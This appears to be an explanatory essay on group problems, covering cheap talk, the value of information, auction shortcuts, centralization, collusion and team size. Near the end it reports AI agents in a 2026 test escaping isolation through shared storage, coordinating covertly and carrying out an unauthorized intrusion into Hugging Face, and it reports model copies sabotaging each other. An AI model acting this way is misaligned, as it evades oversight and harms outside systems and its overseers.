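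Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the safety document worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious within its own part. It did not lead agents to test more or notice more harm, and the three behaviours explained only 6 per cent of its effect. One could separate cognition from coordination more clearly by automatically sending every programmer the test results for the complete program, without naming a lead. If the programmers then fixed the program, missing knowledge would have been the main obstacle. The team would still need someone to take charge if they all saw the results and still left the work to one another.

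## How do the three problems interact, and where does the division blur?

The programmers in the sepsis experiment seem to have had a cognition problem and a coordination problem at once. In other groups, one problem causes another. For example, an agent whose aims differ from its colleagues' may have a reason to mislead them, which can leave the group short of information.

### Biased reports

Suppose a branch manager knows how much money the branch needs, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. Head office wants to provide exactly that amount, but the manager wants £10,000 more. The manager sends a message, and head office then sets the budget. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the budget and the amount it wants. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because sending them does not itself change either side's loss, and head office can neither check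 them nor commit itself to rewarding honesty.

Head office cannot rely on exact reports here. If it believed every figure, a manager who needed £40,000 would ask for £50,000. If it subtracted £10,000 from every request, the manager would ask for £60,000.

Vaguer reports can work. Suppose "low" means a need below £30,000 and "high" means anything above. Head office then sets the budget at the average need in the reported range, which is £15,000 for "low" and £65,000 for "high". A manager who needs exactly £30,000 wants £40,000. Both budgets miss that by £25,000, so this manager has no preference between them. A manager who needs less prefers the smaller budget, and one who needs more prefers the larger, so neither has a reason to lie.

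Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which interval contains the truth. In the budget example, each interval must be longer than the one below it by £40,000, which is four times the manager's bias, so there is no room for a third interval. A bias of £5,000 would leave room for three. With a bias of £25,000 or more, there is only one interval, and head office learns nothing from the messages.

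The manager gains nothing overall from the vagueness, because the average budget is £50,000, the same as the average need. Exaggeration brings the branch no extra money and only makes its budgets less accurate. The two sides can also end up in a worse equilibrium than the one with "low" and "high", where head office ignores all messages and the manager has no reason to send meaningful ones. They then have a coordination problem as well, because both would benefit from a shared understanding of the two words.

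People do not follow the theory exactly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers sometimes trusted biased messages too much and sometimes too little. Researchers are still studying whether language models behave the same way. The link between bias and vagueness has more support. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), people pass on less information when their preferences differ, and Condorelli and Furlan found the same tendency in simulations of reinforcement-learning agents.

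### When information does harm

Better information cannot hurt a well-run team, but it can hurt people with separate interests even when nobody lies. The classic example is insurance, which economists usually credit to Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farms, with equal probability, and the other will earn 100. Each farmer's payoff is the square root of their income, so extra money matters less to a richer farmer. If they agree in advance to share the income, each gets 50, for a payoff of 7.1. But suppose that before they can agree, an accurate forecast reveals which farm will flood. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share, and gets a payoff of 10 while the other gets 0. The forecast therefore reduces each farmer's expected payoff from 7.1 to 5, which is equivalent to cutting a guaranteed income from 50 to 25.

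The forecast would do no harm if the farmers had already signed a binding agreement, or if they were a family that shared its money. It could help if it gave them time to move some of the crop. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model, where public information helps people react to shocks but makes it harder to share risk. Under some conditions, society would be better off without the information, even if it is free and precise.

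### When a shortcut rewards lying

A lack of computing power can also undermine honesty. Groves's scheme gives each person a reason to want the best outcome for the group, but someone must find that outcome. In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid for combinations of items, such as a take-off slot at one airport and a landing slot at another. Fifty items can be combined in more than a million billion ways, and no known method always finds the best allocation in a manageable time.

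An organiser could instead use a fast program that finds a fairly good allocation, and calculate the payments from it in the usual way. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that people may then gain by lying. In their simplest example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty program gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid $1.5 million, because she would then be the second-highest bidder and get it for $1 million.

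Alice's lie corrects the program's mistake, since the item goes to the person who values it most. But Bob has a similar reason to bid less than Alice. If Alice bids $1.5 million and Bob, underestimating Carol, bids $0.9 million, Carol wins. No bidder has a dominant strategy, so all three must guess what the others will do.

Nisan and Ronen prove that this happens with essentially every reasonable shortcut for combinatorial auctions. They call a shortcut reasonable if an item only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. Other researchers have looked for different equilibria bidders could use, but Nisan and Ronen see no obvious way for bidders to settle on one.

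Their own remedy is to let bidders appeal. Each bidder reports honestly and may also suggest a different set of bids for the program to try. The mechanism uses the result only if it is better according to the original reports. A bidder who knows of a useful lie can therefore submit it as an appeal instead. This gives bidders a good reason to be honest, though a weaker one than a dominant strategy would give, because it assumes they know of no lie that would work better than an appeal.

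### Agreeing to match but not on where

Interests can also conflict over which convention to adopt. Suppose two firms must choose a technical standard for products that work together:

| | B picks A's standard | B picks B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks A's standard** | A gets 9, B gets 3 | Both get 0 |
| **A picks B's standard** | Both get 0 | A gets 3, B gets 9 |

Game theorists call this the *battle of the sexes*, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. If the firms fail to match, they have a coordination problem, as Holmes and Moriarty did when they wanted to meet but preferred different stations.

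An agreement on either standard would hold, but the firms must bargain to reach it. Each could try to make the other accept its standard by building its factories around it first, but if both do so, both get 0. Each could also exaggerate the cost of switching. In the equilibrium where neither firm is certain to give way, each picks its own standard three quarters of the time. They then match only three times out of eight and average 2.25 each, less than either would get by accepting the other's standard.

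Sharing the joint payoff equally would give each firm 6 under either standard. This would end their disagreement, but, like the matching robots, they would still need a convention.

### With or without a head office

A firm could avoid such bargaining by letting head office decide. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies when this is a good idea. As in the earlier example, two managers set prices and each knows only their local market, but here each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between ½ and 1. The managers either talk to each other and set their own prices, or report to a head office that sets both prices to maximise total profit. In both cases, all messages are cheap talk.

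The managers exaggerate in both arrangements. If local conditions justify a £1 price rise, head office will approve less to keep the two prices similar, so the manager claims that conditions justify more. Without a head office, the manager exaggerates to pull the other manager's price closer to their own.

As matching prices becomes more important, head office gives less weight to local conditions, and the managers exaggerate more when they report to it. They exaggerate less to each other, because each wants to match the other's price. The table applies the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to managers who care only about their own divisions. k measures the importance of matching prices, and a lower loss is better.

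| k | Uncertainty left after reports to head office | Uncertainty left after managers talk | Loss with head office | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 3% | 23% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| **2** | 10% | 18% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| **20** | 14% | 15% | 1.12 | 1.14 |

Head office always receives better reports than the managers send each other, because its aims are closer to each manager's than the managers' aims are to each other. But the managers know their own markets exactly, so they do better without head office when matching matters little. If λ is below 17/28 (about 0.61), they do better without it however much matching matters, though the advantage can be very small. At λ = 0.6 and k = 2, the loss is 0.839 without head office and 0.843 with it, compared with 0.80 for managers who share everything they know and care equally about both divisions.

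Alfred Sloan relied on this kind of exchange at General Motors in the 1920s. He set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could share ideas, but left the divisions in control of their own decisions.

The result depends on head office being unable to commit in advance to a rule for using the managers' reports. If it could commit, central control would never be worse than letting the managers decide. The choice between the two also wouldn't matter if pay made the managers care equally about both divisions, but they would then have less reason to work hard for their own.

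Alonso and colleagues use "coordination" to mean keeping the two decisions close together. The losses in their model come from conflicting interests and from the information that managers hide as a result. These losses are not coordination problems in the narrow sense, because an agreement on prices would not hold.

### When a simple rule beats good judgement

Coordination can also require decision makers to ignore their own information. Suppose survivors are equally likely to be at the left or right site, and each of two robots has a sensor that identifies the correct site 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The team scores 10 if both robots go to the correct site, 4 if both go to the wrong one, where they can still repair a road, and 0 if they split up.

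If each robot follows its own sensor, the team averages 6.56. If both always go left, it averages 7, even though this rule uses no information. If robot A can name a site in one message and both go there, the average rises to 8.8. Sharing both readings would not raise it further, because when the sensors disagree, neither is more likely to be right.

Garicano and Prat describe a more general result by Segal, who studied two people choosing one of many joint actions. Suppose there are 10,000 options, each person finds one in 100 acceptable, and their tastes are unrelated. On average, one option suits both. But any option one person names has only a 1 per cent chance of suiting the other, so they may have to discuss dozens before they find it. In problems of this kind, as the number of options grows, a moderate amount of discussion is barely better than letting one person decide. Discussion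 is more useful when people have related information or a common way of listing the options.

Agents may also have trouble finding an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding one is, in general, as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. When a game has several equilibria, two agents that use different shortcuts may each find a good equilibrium but not the same one, so their choices may not match. More computing power might help them find the equilibria, but they would still need a shared rule for choosing one.

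### Who counts as the group?

A group that solves all three problems can do great harm to people outside it. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers purchase 100 − P units at a price of P. If the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to zero, they earn almost nothing, and the buyers get goods worth about 5,000 more to them than they pay. If the sellers instead agree on a price of 50, they earn 2,500 between them, and the buyers' gain falls to 1,250. The buyers lose about 3,750, which is about 1,250 more than the sellers gain.

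To keep the price at 50, the sellers must work out how buyers respond to prices, choose the same price and resist undercutting each other. Competition authorities try to make each step harder. They may stop rivals from exchanging sales figures, ban agreements on prices, and offer leniency to the first firm that confesses. Hammond and colleagues count collusion as a failure because of this kind of harm. Ann and Bob colluded on a smaller scale when they both lied to the pivot mechanism.

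Garicano and Prat describe a model by Calvo, de Marti and Prat in which units of a firm choose how much effort to put into communicating with one another. Even without collusion, units that start to share a payoff communicate more among themselves and less with the rest of the firm. A firm that rewards each national office as a team may therefore reduce communication between its engineers in different countries.

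Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated found a storage area they could all reach and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, based partly on false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had solved enough of their coordination problem to act together, but their shared beliefs were wrong and their actions harmed outsiders.

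### How large should a group be?

All three problems tend to get worse as groups grow. Imas and colleagues use this to explain why one giant firm does not employ everyone. Their model separates *competence*, which is skill at the work itself, from *coordination*, which determines how productivity changes as a firm adds workers. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1).

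L is the firm's competence, φ measures the gains from dividing up the work, and y measures how well the workers coordinate. Dividing the work helps a lot at first and then less and less. If y is below 1, the cost of dealing with more colleagues eventually outweighs it. Output per worker is highest at

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

With φ = 1.75 and y = 0.75, the best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. At a competence of 1.8, a person working alone produces 3.6 units, compared with 5.0 per member in a team of six and 4.8 per member in a team of twelve. Doubling everyone's competence would double all three figures but leave the best size at 6. Raising y to 0.95 would increase the best size to 34, and above y = 1 there is no limit, because each new worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc and describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts.

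Their y covers more than coordination in the narrow sense. It includes information lost when people hand work over, the tendency of subteams to pursue their own goals, and a lack of shared norms. These three correspond roughly to cognition, cooperation and coordination problems. Two firms could therefore have the same y for different reasons, one because its staff shirk and the other because its staff cannot keep up with their messages.

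Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of one AI model may avoid some human limits because they can share internal representations, pass on their complete working notes and pursue one objective. The claim looks strongest for cooperation, because a designer can give every copy the same goal and the copies have no careers to protect. But this advantage depends on the instructions the designer gives. When Anthropic gave copies of one model conflicting instructions, the copies sabotaged each other's work.

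Identical reasoning could also help copies that need to make the same choice, but it is less useful when they need to make different choices, since two copies with the same information may pick the same job.

The case is weakest for cognition. Copies can send each other everything they know, but reading it still takes time, and in TeamGym irrelevant messages sharply reduced success. Copies also share weaknesses. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each have a competence of 1.8 alone, but a balanced team of the two has a competence of 5. A team made up only of copies of the coder would stay at 1.8.

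The evidence so far suggests that AI teams remain below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team would increase output by only 39 to 60 per cent. They also report that Noam Brown attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to agents working together. However, Ord's estimates describe only current systems, and they leave out the time saved by using teams, which may be the main advantage of teams.

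### Can the problems be separated in practice?

These cases suggest an objection to the whole division. If biased managers withhold information, limited computing power makes lying worthwhile, and firms must bargain over a convention, then perhaps real groups have one tangled problem, and dividing it into three obscures this. In the budget example, the single-change test gives two answers, because either telling head office the true need or removing the manager's bias would make its budgets accurate.

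The answers still lead to different remedies, which have different effects. The table shows the typical error in the branch's budget, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| Situation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| **Head office ignores all messages** | £28,900 |
| **Both sides agree what "low" and "high" mean** | £17,600 |
| **New pay scheme halves the bias, and they agree on three words** | £12,600 |
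| **Auditor reveals the true need** | £0 |

Agreeing on the meaning of two words costs almost nothing and removes more than a third of the error. Further agreements don't help, because the manager would not keep a promise to report the exact figure. Head office must then pay for either an auditor or a better pay scheme. If it described the whole loss as "poor communication", it might keep asking the manager for clearer reports, which cannot reduce the error further while the bias remains.
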